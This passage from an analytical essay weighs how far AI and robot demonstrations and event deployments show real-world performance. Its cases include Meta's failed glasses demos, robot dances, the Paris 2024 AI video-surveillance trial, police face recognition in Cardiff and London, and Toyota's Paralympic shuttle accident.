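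The university was also easy to catch because thousands of people know what a Go2 looks like. Visitors have much less to recognise when a company puts its own name and interface on another company's language model.

### Meta's failed glasses demonstrations

Unlike in these cases, Meta's preparation for its Connect conference in September 2025 made its products look worse. A cook, Jack Mancuso, asked the AI assistant in his smart glasses for help making a steak sauce. It told him that he had already combined the base ingredients, which he hadn't, and repeated this when he asked again what to do first. Later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, failed several times to answer a video call on a new pair of glasses.

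Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained afterwards that when Mancuso started the assistant, it also started on all the other Meta glasses in the building. Meta had sent the assistant's traffic to a separate development server to protect the demonstration, but this included traffic from everyone in the building, and the server couldn't handle it. There had been fewer glasses during rehearsals. Bosworth blamed the failed call on a bug Meta had never seen before. The display had gone to sleep just as the call came in.

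If this is correct, the first failure was mostly evidence about the event. A home cook would not use Meta's development server or share a room with hundreds of other pairs of glasses. The audience would have been wrong to conclude that the assistant usually fails in kitchens.

The second failure is harder to dismiss, because displays also go to sleep and calls also come in during ordinary use. Suppose the bug appears only when a call arrives within a tenth of a second of the display going to sleep, and the display does so 50 times in a 16-hour day. About one call in 11,500 would then fail. If a million users each took one call a day, about 87 calls would fail daily. A bug that rare would be unlikely to appear in front of an audience, so it may have been more common. Bosworth said that Meta had since fixed it.

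His explanation is plausible and specific, but it comes from the company, which would prefer a cause that customers would never encounter. Exhibitors rarely explain a success this way, although a success can depend just as much on a special server.

### How robots learn a dance

At China's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026, Unitree's humanoid robots performed martial arts alongside people, with spins, jumps and backflips. A year earlier, robots at the gala had walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. Understanding AI (2026) reports that nobody teleoperated the robots during the 2026 performance.

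To produce a routine like this, engineers commonly record a human performer, or animate the movements on a computer, and adapt the result to the robot's proportions and the range of its joints. They then train a neural network in simulation to follow the movements without falling. The network scores higher the closer it stays to the target, and it improves over an enormous number of attempts. Engineers also vary the simulated friction, weight and delays so that the network can handle differences between the simulation and the real machine. Finally, they test it on real robots and rehearse the timing.

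The choreography therefore sets each robot's moves in advance, but not exactly how the robot performs them. No two landings are identical, so the network has to keep correcting the robot's posture from its sensor readings. A clean backflip is good evidence that the network can do this, at least on a flat stage.

A robot demonstration is also evidence about the robot's motors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), robots learning by trial and error used to break whenever a movement went wrong. Newer electric motors can give slightly on impact, so the robots survive failed movements.

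A dancing robot doesn't have to handle objects. Brian Machado, the head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything." A cup can slip, tip over or break. Most current robot models learn which positions to move to but little about how hard to push. Robots can make up for this by moving slowly, which is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas is graceful when it touches only the floor and sluggish when it picks up car parts.

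Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their robots could manage any staircase or doorway. Neither said yes, and Hurst answered, "Not reliably."

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 simple household tasks for robots, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within four months, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot doing ten of them, which Holson called "wild". But the robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts, and on nearly all the tasks it took four to ten times as long as a person. It also needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to learn to turn a sock inside out.

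A dance also ends before heat becomes a problem. An analyst quoted by Understanding AI said in July 2026 that Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, could work for 5 to 15 minutes before it had to stop for about 10 minutes.

### From one success to other tasks

People who have seen an AI system succeed at one task form expectations about how it will do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing how a model had answered one question and judging how well it would do on another. The researchers found that these judgements were predictable but often wrong.

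They also found that when mistakes do a lot of harm, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. As a made-up example, suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 questions right and people trust it with all of them. A weak model would get 70 right, but its errors are so obvious that people give it only 40 easy questions, and it gets 39 of those right. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a mistake costs $20, the weak model earns its users $19 and the strong one loses them $110.

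Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people judge a task's difficulty for AI by its difficulty for humans. As a result, people read too much into an AI system's success at tasks humans find hard and its failure at tasks humans find easy. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, potential users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was also unlike anything a person would say.

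These experiments used questions and chatbots, so they don't measure how audiences react to robots. But robots seem especially likely to cause the same error. Most adults can pick up a drink can but can't do a backflip, while a robot may do the backflip more easily. Karol Hausman, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, including himself, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". Hurst's remark to Ars Technica about dancing robots suggests that a human shape makes the error worse.

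### When customers get the tuning too

Companies can fairly object that a demonstration without any tuning would be unrealistic, because ordinary customers also get a tuned system. Camera software needs settings for each site, as it did in Paris in 2024, and almost every working robot needs training for its particular job.

Whether this objection holds depends on whether each new site gets the same tuning as the showcase. Understanding AI describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that moves boxes of medicine from warehouse shelves to a chute. Galbot has to train the robot for each new product, which the company says takes five minutes. If Galbot showed the robot at a trade fair with boxes it had been trained on, that would be fair evidence of how it would perform in a warehouse where Galbot had trained it on every product. A warehouse with 5,000 products would need about 417 hours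 of training at the start. Adding 20 products a week would then take less than two hours of training a week, which many customers might accept.

Similarly, Waymo maps streets in detail before its cars carry passengers on them, so a demonstration ride on a mapped route resembles its ordinary service. Tesla's 2016 drive also used a mapped route, but Tesla was selling cars to people who would drive them wherever they liked. The drive might have been fair evidence for a taxi company that worked only on routes its engineers had mapped. The Georgetown researchers had a more basic problem, because they could not have repeated their tuning for every Russian text, however much time they had.

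A buyer can learn a lot by asking how long the company took to prepare. At a conference held by the chip maker Nvidia in March 2026, the start-up Generalist showed a two-armed robot taking a phone out of its box and putting it back. Several roboticists told Understanding AI that it was the most impressive demonstration there. They were struck that Generalist said it had prepared in a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. A change in lighting could make many earlier demonstrations fail.

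In August 2026, Generalist announced that its newest model could learn a task from a single human demonstration. If customers can do the same in their own buildings, tuning will take so little work that the difference between a prepared showcase and an ordinary site will matter much less. Robots may take longer to cope with unfamiliar objects. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, said his company had basically solved the problem of new backgrounds, but he gave a harder example, in which a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given one with buckles.

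Even a machine built identically to the one on show changes with use. Some of Agility's robots began to fall over after working at customers' sites for a while. A leg failed whenever one of them crouched, then worked normally if the robot stood up again. Engineers found that a circuit board in the leg had gradually bent until crouching pulled a cable loose. The problem appeared only after thousands of steps, so a new robot could have crouched repeatedly in front of visitors without falling.

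## Event conditions and ordinary conditions: video surveillance at the Paris 2024 Games

The fifth premise is that conditions at the event resemble ordinary ones. An event deployment should satisfy it better than a demonstration does, because cameras at a railway station film whoever walks past. France tested AI video surveillance around the Paris 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, under a law that also required an evaluation. The report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), counts false alerts, lists what caused the software to make errors and describes what staff did with the alerts.

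Four organisations used the software: the Paris police, the national rail operator SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the town of Cannes. The evaluation committee included members of parliament, academics and lawyers, but also representatives of the organisations it was evaluating. Its members visited control rooms during the Games, although the police failed to tell them in time about a few sites. The four organisations supplied the figures, and each chose its own way of counting.

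### How the system worked

The trial covered sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could look for eight things in live video: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusion into a closed area, people on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, dangerously dense crowds and fires. The law banned face recognition and any other use of biometric data. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone.

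Private vendors had trained the software on short video clips labelled by whether they showed, for example, a fall. Staff then calibrated it for each camera by choosing what to detect, drawing the zones of the picture to monitor, and setting thresholds such as the number of people per square metre. During the event, the software alerted a video operator when the video matched these settings.

The alert gave only the type of event, the camera and the time. It did not mark the bag or the person in the picture, so the operator had to find the cause, often using neighbouring cameras, and decide whether to send anyone. The trial therefore tested the software together with the operators who checked its results.

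The software did not learn from the footage it analysed, and the vendors installed only some of their updates in time for the Olympics. When results improved, it was mostly because people had positioned the cameras better, redrawn the zones or changed the thresholds.

Five systems had competed in laboratory tests on footage that the interior ministry had produced. Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for public transport, so the police, SNCF and RATP all used its software. Cannes used Videtics's system. A third winner, ChapsVision, had a contract for regions where nobody ran a trial. Most of the results are therefore about one product, Wintics's software.

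*Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (Sénat, 2025), a summary from the French Senate's law committee, counts 47 uses at about 30 events, with about 800 cameras in about 70 places. The total cost was about €0.9 million. SNCF alone has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, which explains the appeal of software that picks out the few worth watching.

### Correct alerts and useful alerts

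Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, but a correct alert can still be useless. An intrusion alert for a maintenance worker on a closed track is correct, because staff told the software to detect anyone there, but it doesn't help the operator, since the worker is supposed to be there. The table gives results for both correctness and usefulness, with percentages calculated from the counts that the Comité d'évaluation published.

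| User and period | Task | Alerts | Correct | Precision | Useful in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 270 | 102 | 38% | 21 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Dense crowds | 5 | 5 | 100% | No intervention |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 74% | 6 interventions |
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 22% | 2 |
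| RATP, Olympics | Dense crowds | 346 | 305 | 88% | 1 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Dense crowds | 401 | 359 | 90% | 55 across all four police tasks |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% | Included in the 55 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% | Included in the 55 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 100% | Included in the 55 |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable across organisations because each organisation counted something different. SNCF counted objects it considered relevant, RATP counted alerts that its operators passed on to the security control room, and the police counted alerts that led the command room to take some action. Some of the perfect scores also rest on very few alerts. By the formula for a clean run, five correct alerts in a row are compatible with a precision as low as 55%.

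SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Its other figures don't quite support this. It counted 660 correct intrusion alerts over six events. If the Olympics were one of the six, they produced at most 767 correct alerts, or 78% of the 989, counting all 660 for intrusions, 102 for objects and five for crowds. Over all six events, no more than 58% of SNCF's alerts were correct.

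The average also obscures how much the tasks differed. Intrusion accounted for 714 of the 989 alerts, so the average mostly reflects that task. For abandoned objects, 168 of the 270 alerts were false, mostly because the software had reacted to station furniture (94 cases) or to reflections, puddles and light (35 cases). Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning or maintenance equipment, which left 21 relevant alerts, or about one in 13 of the 270. The 80% figure would therefore mislead a station manager who wanted the software to find abandoned bags.

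The system might be useful even if only one alert in 13 is relevant. SNCF has to secure the area around an abandoned object about 14,000 times a year, and its staff have 20 minutes after finding one to look for an explanation. If they find a bag sooner, its owner is more likely to be nearby, and they may not need to clear the platform. If an operator takes a minute to check each alert, finding one relevant object takes about 13 minutes of work, which costs far less than stopping the trains. SNCF did not need extra operators to handle the alerts, and five of its six video operators wanted the trials to continue.

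RATP received 1,569 correct alerts and 516 false ones during the Olympics. Its operators passed on 14 of these 2,085 alerts to the control room, or about one in 149. Over the whole trial they passed on 62. RATP described all 62 as operational interventions based on an alert, but according to the Comité d'évaluation, they were passed on for further checks and only a few led to an intervention.

The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. For the Paralympics they reported the 55 useful alerts, but the committee credits the software with only one police intervention in a situation that officers would otherwise have missed, an intrusion at the rowing and canoeing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne.

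SNCF counted seven interventions, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. One alert led staff to a person crawling under the front of a train on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. SNCF argued that an accident there could have disrupted trains to London for hours during the Games. That alert may have mattered more than hundreds of correct alerts about buckets and brooms, which is a reason not to judge the system by counts alone.

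### Two alarms a minute in Cannes

The worst results came from the Cannes film festival in May 2024. The town connected 17 fixed cameras to the software for 13 days and assigned one police officer per shift, around the clock, to handle the alarms. The software raised 37,194 alarms, about two a minute. Officers handled 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Everyone the software flagged as an intruder was a security guard at the festival hall.

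Only the detection of intrusions and wrong-way movement worked. The weapon detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed some guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. The municipal police concluded that the system had occupied staff who could have been more useful elsewhere.

The town had calibrated the cameras on only four days, because an interior ministry representative had to be present each time. It used the software again later that year at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and a Christmas market, with better results. For these events it had longer to prepare, chose lower cameras and raised the thresholds. The ministry's representative was now an officer who knew the area, and Videtics had set up an on-call service.

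At the Christmas market, the software detected soldiers' guns, which it had missed in May. It also detected toy guns and a blunt katana won at a fairground stall, and officers went to check the katana. Pushchairs and shoulder straps still caused false alarms. At the marathon, the wrong-way detector had its directions reversed, and the vendor did not fix it before the race ended. At the awards ceremony, some detection zones were in the wrong places because of poor coordination with the organisers.

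The evidence that the software improved comes largely from what officers told the committee. They had good reason to be happier, since they had far fewer alarms to deal with, but a higher threshold reduces alarms even if the software is no better at telling a gun from a pushchair. The detection of soldiers' guns is stronger evidence, because a higher threshold alone would make the software less likely to detect them, though it doesn't show how many other guns the software missed.

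### What the Games changed

The committee found the software less useful during the Olympics than at everyday sports and cultural events, although lawmakers had justified the trial by the security needs of the Games. This was mainly because the Games had so many police officers, soldiers, transport staff, private guards and volunteers that they usually noticed a problem before an alert could help. At one stadium, the police had pointed a camera at a side entrance where officers were already checking everyone who came in.

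SNCF responded by choosing stations where the software was more likely to be useful. It excluded those near the Stade de France, which had plenty of staff, and those where nobody could reach an intruder in time. This was sensible, but it means the results describe stations with a particular level of staffing.

Thresholds also affected the results. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Games. In Cannes, the software never reported a dangerously dense crowd during the festival. Staff commonly set the density alert to trigger only above a high threshold, for example more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. They had good reason to avoid overwhelming operators with alerts, but nobody can tell whether a detector works if it never produces an alert.

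Suppose the software produces 100 alerts at a low threshold, of which 40 are real. Staff then raise the threshold until the software produces only ten alerts, of which nine are real. Precision rises from 40% to 90%, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who saw only that figure, but the software now misses 31 real events it used to detect.

Bad weather reduced the software's precision. Many cameras had been calibrated in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics caused so many errors that staff had to switch some off temporarily. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and extra furniture brought in for the Games set off alerts for abandoned objects. The software also performed worse at night, and better in corridors than in open spaces.

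Other errors had more to do with the camera's perspective. A camera turns a three-dimensional station into a flat picture, so the head and chest of someone standing on a platform may appear over the track. If the detection zone covers that part of the picture, the software reports an intrusion. Staff can redraw the zone, but they need time to notice the problem. SNCF's false alerts fell from 66% of all alerts during calibration to about 42% over the six events that followed.

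During the Games, RATP's operators had a dedicated room and worked in pairs to check doubtful alerts. They could phone the project team at any time, and the vendor was on call for technical problems. RATP had also planned extra staff. An ordinary metro station might have the same software but only one operator, who has other work to do, and no engineer on call.

The police had too little of this preparation. They had trained fewer than ten video operators by the Olympics and about 20 more for the Paralympics. They used temporary cameras that took a few days to install, whereas a permanent camera in Paris takes about a year of planning, permits and building work. Some of the temporary cameras were so high up that the software had trouble counting people in dense crowds. Police commanders also had good reason not to rebuild their procedures around an unfamiliar tool just before the largest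 event of their careers.

The law allowed only trials linked to events at particular risk, which made it hard to see how the software would perform in ordinary use. During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables on three consecutive nights. Not yet knowing the cause, the police considered using the software to detect anyone who approached the cables, but they doubted that this was legal and could not have completed the paperwork in time. People identified the marten by watching the camera footage instead.

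### Missed events

Precision does not measure how many events a system misses. To count those, someone has to watch the same video without relying on the alerts, or stage events and check whether the software detects them. The four organisations rarely did either, and cited a lack of time and staff.

SNCF compared its incident records with the alerts and found that the software had missed no event of the types its cameras were set to detect. This is only partly reassuring, because incidents that nobody noticed are not in the records. When crowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked whether the software should have reported it. None of the cameras with crowd detection had a view of the problem, so the software had not made an error, but it had not made passengers in the crowd any safer either.

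In Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols that had walked into a closed area. The committee asked whether any other patrols had done so, and the police checked and confirmed that none had. Detecting both patrols is a good result, but two cases are too few to rule out a detection rate as low as 22%.

The Comité d'évaluation had wanted staff to deliberately leave bags, start small fires and enter closed areas. RATP considered using its employees to simulate a crowd movement in a closed station, but dropped the idea because it was not sure the law allowed it.

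Staged tests could have been fairly small. If staff had left 59 bags in various places and the software had detected every one, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such bags in such places. The tests would have needed to include busy platforms, because the software worked best when the area around a bag was empty. In a crowd, it could wrongly identify a passer-by as the owner and raise no alert.

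### Why the errors run both ways

An invented example shows why it is unsafe to conclude either that the Games were a hard test and the software would do better on an ordinary day, or that they were an easy test and it would do worse.

Suppose 20 people a day enter a closed part of a station, and the software reports 80% of them, whether or not staff have already noticed them. During the Games, staff notice 18, and the software reports an average of 1.6 of the other two. On an ordinary day, staff notice only five, and the software reports an average of 12 of the other 15. The same software therefore finds more than seven times as many people whom staff missed on an ordinary day as it did during the Games.

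To be useful, an alert must also bring someone to the scene in time. If guards arrived in time for 95% of alerts during the Games and 30% on an ordinary day, there would be about 1.5 useful alerts a day during the Games and 3.6 on an ordinary day. Results from the Games would then understate how useful the software is on ordinary days. If guards were so scarce on an ordinary day that they arrived in time for only 10% of alerts, the ordinary figure would fall to 1.2, and results from the Games would overstate the software's usefulness.

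The committee similarly concluded from what it saw that the software was most useful where there were too few officers to cover an area but enough to respond quickly. The best example was Vaires-sur-Marne, where the closed area was large and had no permanent patrols, but officers on bicycles could get there fast and drones helped them check alerts. Even there, animals, insects and branches moving in the wind triggered many false alerts.

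Some failures had little to do with the Games. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs and reflections from fountains at sunrise. In Cannes, the software classified the pavement as a person on the ground. The Paris police dropped fall detection after the calibration phase because any object of about the right size set it off. Ordinary streets also have headlights and pavements, so users have good reason to expect the same errors there. Intrusion detection is harder to judge because its usefulness depends heavily on how many staff are nearby.

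### What people concluded from the trial

Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told a parliamentary committee on 25 September 2024 that he was personally "very favourable" to renewing the trial. The Paralympics had ended only weeks earlier, and the evaluation came out about four months later. His force had kept no statistics for the Olympics, but it had figures for the Paralympics and the experience of its officers. One officer had told the evaluators during the Olympics that the software was "maybe the future, not the present".

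The government office that coordinated the Games went further, saying that the trial had demonstrated technical performance for several tasks, including detecting crowd movements. But SNCF and RATP received no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics, and the police reported two during the Paralympics. The committee considered the results for that task uncertain, which fits the evidence much better.

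The Comité d'évaluation described the operational value of the software as "limited but real". The committee considered it limited because performance varied so much and the alerts led to very few interventions, but real because the software let some operators concentrate on situations that deserved attention and use staff on the ground more effectively. It also wrote that the trial could not support a general judgement on AI video surveillance because it involved few products and focused on an exceptional event.

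In February 2025, the Senate's law committee concluded that the results were too limited and incomplete to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The committee recommended another trial, with longer use outside major events, more freedom for users to choose and calibrate the software, and a more independent evaluation. It argued that the number of interventions should not be the only measure of success, because an alert can help an operator even if they decide not to send anyone.

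This was a reasonable reading of the evidence on intrusion. It fits less well with the evidence on fires and falls, since those detectors had failed on things found in almost any street. The evaluators had asked whether lawmakers should remove those two tasks if the trial continued with the same technology.

Civil liberties groups opposed the trial mainly for other reasons. The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net told the evaluators that the Games were a pretext for introducing intrusive surveillance, that the software was barely effective, and that the authorities already intended to keep it. The Human Rights League feared that operators would follow the alerts instead of looking for danger themselves, and that the software would lead to fewer staff on the ground. Better precision would address only part of this criticism, and might strengthen the fear that the authorities would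 extend the system.

The handful of interventions gives critics only weak evidence that the software would be useless elsewhere, because so many police officers were present. Supporters who attribute the low number to the police presence can't then treat the trial as proof that the software works without it. SNCF came close to doing this when it said that use in a normal period would very probably have dealt with many more situations. It may be right, but the trial did not test the software under those conditions.

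In a survey of 1,005 people for the evaluation, 81% favoured AI cameras that detect risky situations without identifying anyone, even though only one in five said they knew exactly what the trial involved. About 61% had heard of the trial.

### From 2025 to 2030

The original trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament first tried to extend it through a bill on transport security. The Constitutional Council rejected the extension in April 2025 because it lacked even an indirect link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes in a submission to the Council on another law. The rejection was procedural and did not concern how well the software worked.

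A later extension, tied to the 2030 Winter Olympics in France, kept the trial going until 2027. The office that coordinated the Paris Games had argued that the software would help control access to large, unfenced areas in the mountains. Such areas are more like Vaires-sur-Marne than a Paris metro station, so the one police intervention at Vaires-sur-Marne somewhat supports the argument. But the mountains may also have snow and fog, and in Paris even rain made operators switch off cameras.

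In May 2026, lawmakers considered two bills that would expand the use of such software. A senator submitted the *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* on 12 May (Assemblée nationale, 2026). It would make the use of the software general, and it went to the Senate's law committee. A government bill on public order, known as RIPOST, contained an article on the "extension and widening" of the trial, according to the record of a Senate debate (Sénat, 2026).

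The government bill became law that summer, after the Constitutional Council approved almost all of it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that article 50 extends the trial to 2030. Nuñez, who as police chief had supported renewing the trial, was by then interior minister and had championed the law.

The new law also lets the authorities use the software beyond events, around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people, whether that exposure is permanent or due to exceptional circumstances. An authorisation can now last three months instead of one, and the authorities can renew it for as long as the threat persists. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigned against the law, argues that this could make the surveillance almost permanent. A ministerial order will set the list of buildings, which was still unknown in September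 2026.

These sites could provide much better evidence than the Games did of how the software performs in ordinary use. Staff would have months to calibrate a camera in sun, rain and darkness, and they would work with normal numbers of guards. If the rules permit it, they could also stage test events without fitting them around a concert or a football match. But somebody would have to count the failures, and in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the government would reappoint the evaluation committee.

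## Errors counted against use: face recognition, vehicles and line calling

Twelve false alerts in a year would be a bad record for cameras that scanned 1,000 people and a very good one for cameras that scanned three million. The Paris evaluation counted false alerts as a share of all alerts, which doesn't measure how often the software misjudged people who walked past. Calculating an error rate requires a count of use, such as faces scanned, kilometres driven or matches played.

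### Why rare targets produce false alerts

Suppose police cameras at a festival scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Police get nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of about 8%. A critic could truthfully say that about 92% of the alerts were false, and the supplier that the software correctly ignored 99.9% of visitors who weren't wanted.

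If a share p of the crowd is wanted, and the software flags a share d of wanted people and a share f of the others, then

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

With 1,000 wanted people in the same crowd, the same software would produce 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 90%. With 10 wanted people, precision could reach 90% only if f fell to a hundredth of its value. Precision therefore depends on the crowd and the list of wanted people as well as the software, so a figure from one event may not apply to the next.

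### The 2017 Champions League final

South Wales Police first used live face recognition at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. Software from the Japanese company NEC compared faces on camera with a watchlist of about 1,200 people and gave each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.55 triggered an alert. An operator in a van then compared the two pictures and decided whether to send officers.

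South Wales Police's own figures, reported by Fortune (2018), show 2,470 alerts, of which 173 (7%) were correct. The Cardiff University study *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) counted 2,632 alerts, of which operators had judged 78 (3%) correct. This count included alerts for police officers whose photos were on a test watchlist, which may explain part of the difference. Operators had recorded no verdict for about 640 alerts. The deployment led to one arrest.

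Privacy International's *Facial recognition spreads in Wales despite 92% false positive rate* reports that 170,000 people arrived in Cardiff for the match. If each of them passed a camera once, the software wrongly flagged about 1.4% of them. This is a rough estimate because the force could not count the faces it scanned until it added a tool for this later in the year.

Davies and colleagues found two main causes of the false alerts. The threshold was too low, and more than 1,600 alerts had scores of 0.57 or less. Many watchlist photos were also poor. Fifteen people on the list accounted for over a quarter of all alerts, and 13 of them had photos taken outside controlled conditions, in which people were often smiling, squinting or turning their heads.

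The force changed its methods over the following months, and the share of alerts that operators judged correct rose, though not steadily.

| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final | Old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival | Old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match | Mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
| Autumn rugby internationals | New | Mostly 0.57 | 91 | 13 (14%) |
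| Six Nations rugby | New | 0.59 | 48 | 22 (46%) |

The rise from 3% to 46% may not be due to the new algorithm. The old one had reached 61% at the Elvis festival, though on only 18 alerts, after the force raised the threshold and stopped using poor photos. The best evidence for the new algorithm comes from the boxing match, where the force ran it on one laptop with the same camera feeds as the old one. It repeatedly raised alerts that the old algorithm missed, but staff moved the laptop around during the day, so this was not a systematic comparison.

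The 46% is also too high, because it counts alerts that operators judged correct from the pictures. When officers stopped the people concerned, seven of the 22 turned out to be someone else, so at most 15 of the 48 alerts, or 31%, were correct. Officers arrested five people, and most of the remaining cases had no clear outcome.

None of these percentages includes wanted people whom the software missed. As the crowd left the Scotland match, the software stopped detecting faces for 15 to 20 minutes. It couldn't produce a false alert during that time, so the failure didn't lower its precision. In a small field trial, the system recognised about 76% of the people on its list, a figure Davies and colleagues call a very rudimentary indication of accuracy.

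The force defended the technology by citing more than 450 arrests, according to Privacy International. Davies and colleagues counted 18 arrests from live cameras at the deployments for which they had complete data. Most of the 450 probably came from staff using the software to search stored police photos for a match to a picture of a suspect. Those arrests may be good evidence that photo searches work, but they are little evidence of how well live cameras work at a stadium.

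### Face recognition in London

False alerts are now much rarer. London's Metropolitan Police reported 12 in a year in which more than three million faces passed its cameras, or about one in 250,000. The rough estimate for Cardiff was more than 3,000 times higher. Better algorithms probably account for much of the improvement, but stricter thresholds and better photos also reduce false alerts. The count of false alerts does not include wanted people the software missed.

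Two recent trials in London show how much precision depends on who walks past the cameras. The Metropolitan Police ran fixed street cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces with one misidentification and led to 173 arrests, according to OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

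The rate of false alerts per face was similar in both trials. But if every arrest in Croydon followed a correct alert, precision there was over 99%, compared with zero at the stations. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the station figures "laughable". The figures suggest that scanning those passengers against that watchlist was a waste of effort, but not that the software often confuses strangers with wanted people. They also don't show whether any wanted people passed the station cameras undetected.

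The largest recent event deployment was at the Notting Hill Carnival, a two-day street festival in west London. In 2025, face recognition identified 98 people and led to 61 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation*. In 2026 there were 214 alerts and 121 arrests. Officers also stopped 86 registered sex offenders to check that they were obeying their conditions, and arrested seven who weren't.

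Arrests almost doubled, but the force had also installed more cameras, so the increase isn't evidence that the software had improved. If the seven sex offenders are among the 121 people arrested, the arrests and checks account for 200 of the 214 alerts. The other 14 alerts may have been false, or officers may have lost some people in the crowd or decided to take no action.

The force's final update gives neither the number of false alerts nor the number of faces scanned. At the force's annual rate, there would be about four false alerts if a million people each passed a camera once. Carnival costumes might change that rate, since clothing that covered part of the face made recognition less accurate in the Cardiff field trial. Stanisland Magazine's *Notting Hill Carnival* (2026) reports that NEC also supplies the software used at the Carnival, but the Cardiff results are nine years old and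 are not a guide to the company's current software.

Counts of use also matter for claims about bias. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with live face recognition and had false alerts for 10 people, eight of them black, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. If half the people scanned were black, this would be weak evidence of bias, because unbiased software would still produce at least eight black people out of ten about 5% of the time. If 30% were black, it would be strong evidence, because the chance would be only about 0.2%. The force would have to estimate what share of the people who walked past its cameras were black to know how strong the evidence is.

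### Toyota's shuttle in Tokyo

The same problem arises with vehicles at events, where use is measured in distance or trips rather than faces. Toyota (2019) announced that up to 20 of its e-Palette shuttles would carry athletes around the villages at the Tokyo Olympics and Paralympics. It said the shuttles would operate at Level 4, meaning they would drive themselves under defined conditions without relying on a human driver.

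On 26 August 2021, a shuttle hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, at a junction in the Paralympic village. He missed his event because of cuts and bruises, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota to Restart Paralympic Village Driverless Vehicles Following Accident* (2021).

In Toyota's (2021) account of the accident, the shuttle was turning right when it detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator on board judged it safe to go, restarted the shuttle and then began to slow it by hand. The sensors detected a pedestrian approaching and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator pressed the emergency brake, but the shuttle did not stop in time. The junction had no traffic lights and only two guides, who could not keep track of everyone.

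Jiji Press (2022) reported that Tokyo police blamed the operator's negligence and found no fault in the vehicle. The police also said the shuttle had been running at Level 2, where the system only assists a human driver. Even a perfect record in the village would therefore have been poor evidence about the Level 4 service Toyota had announced.

Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said the accident showed that autonomous vehicles were "not yet realistic for normal roads", according to Electrek (2021). He may have been right in 2021, but an accident in which a person overrode a stop is weak evidence for that claim and better evidence that handing control to an operator can be dangerous. A similar accident seems to have happened in the Japanese village of Yahiko in April 2026. Particle.news' *Yahiko Suspends Autonomous Shuttle After Crash That Injured Two*, a summary by a news aggregator, describes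 how a shuttle detected pedestrians and stopped, and how the operator then switched to manual control to steer past them and hit two people.

Toyota's shuttles resumed service five days after the collision, with louder warning sounds and larger crews. The number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20, and operators controlled the speed by hand. Any safe trips after that were evidence about a different service, with more people and less automation. Toyota's analysis of the accident gives no distance or number of trips, so an accident rate can't be calculated from it for either version.

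### The buses at Expo 2025 Osaka

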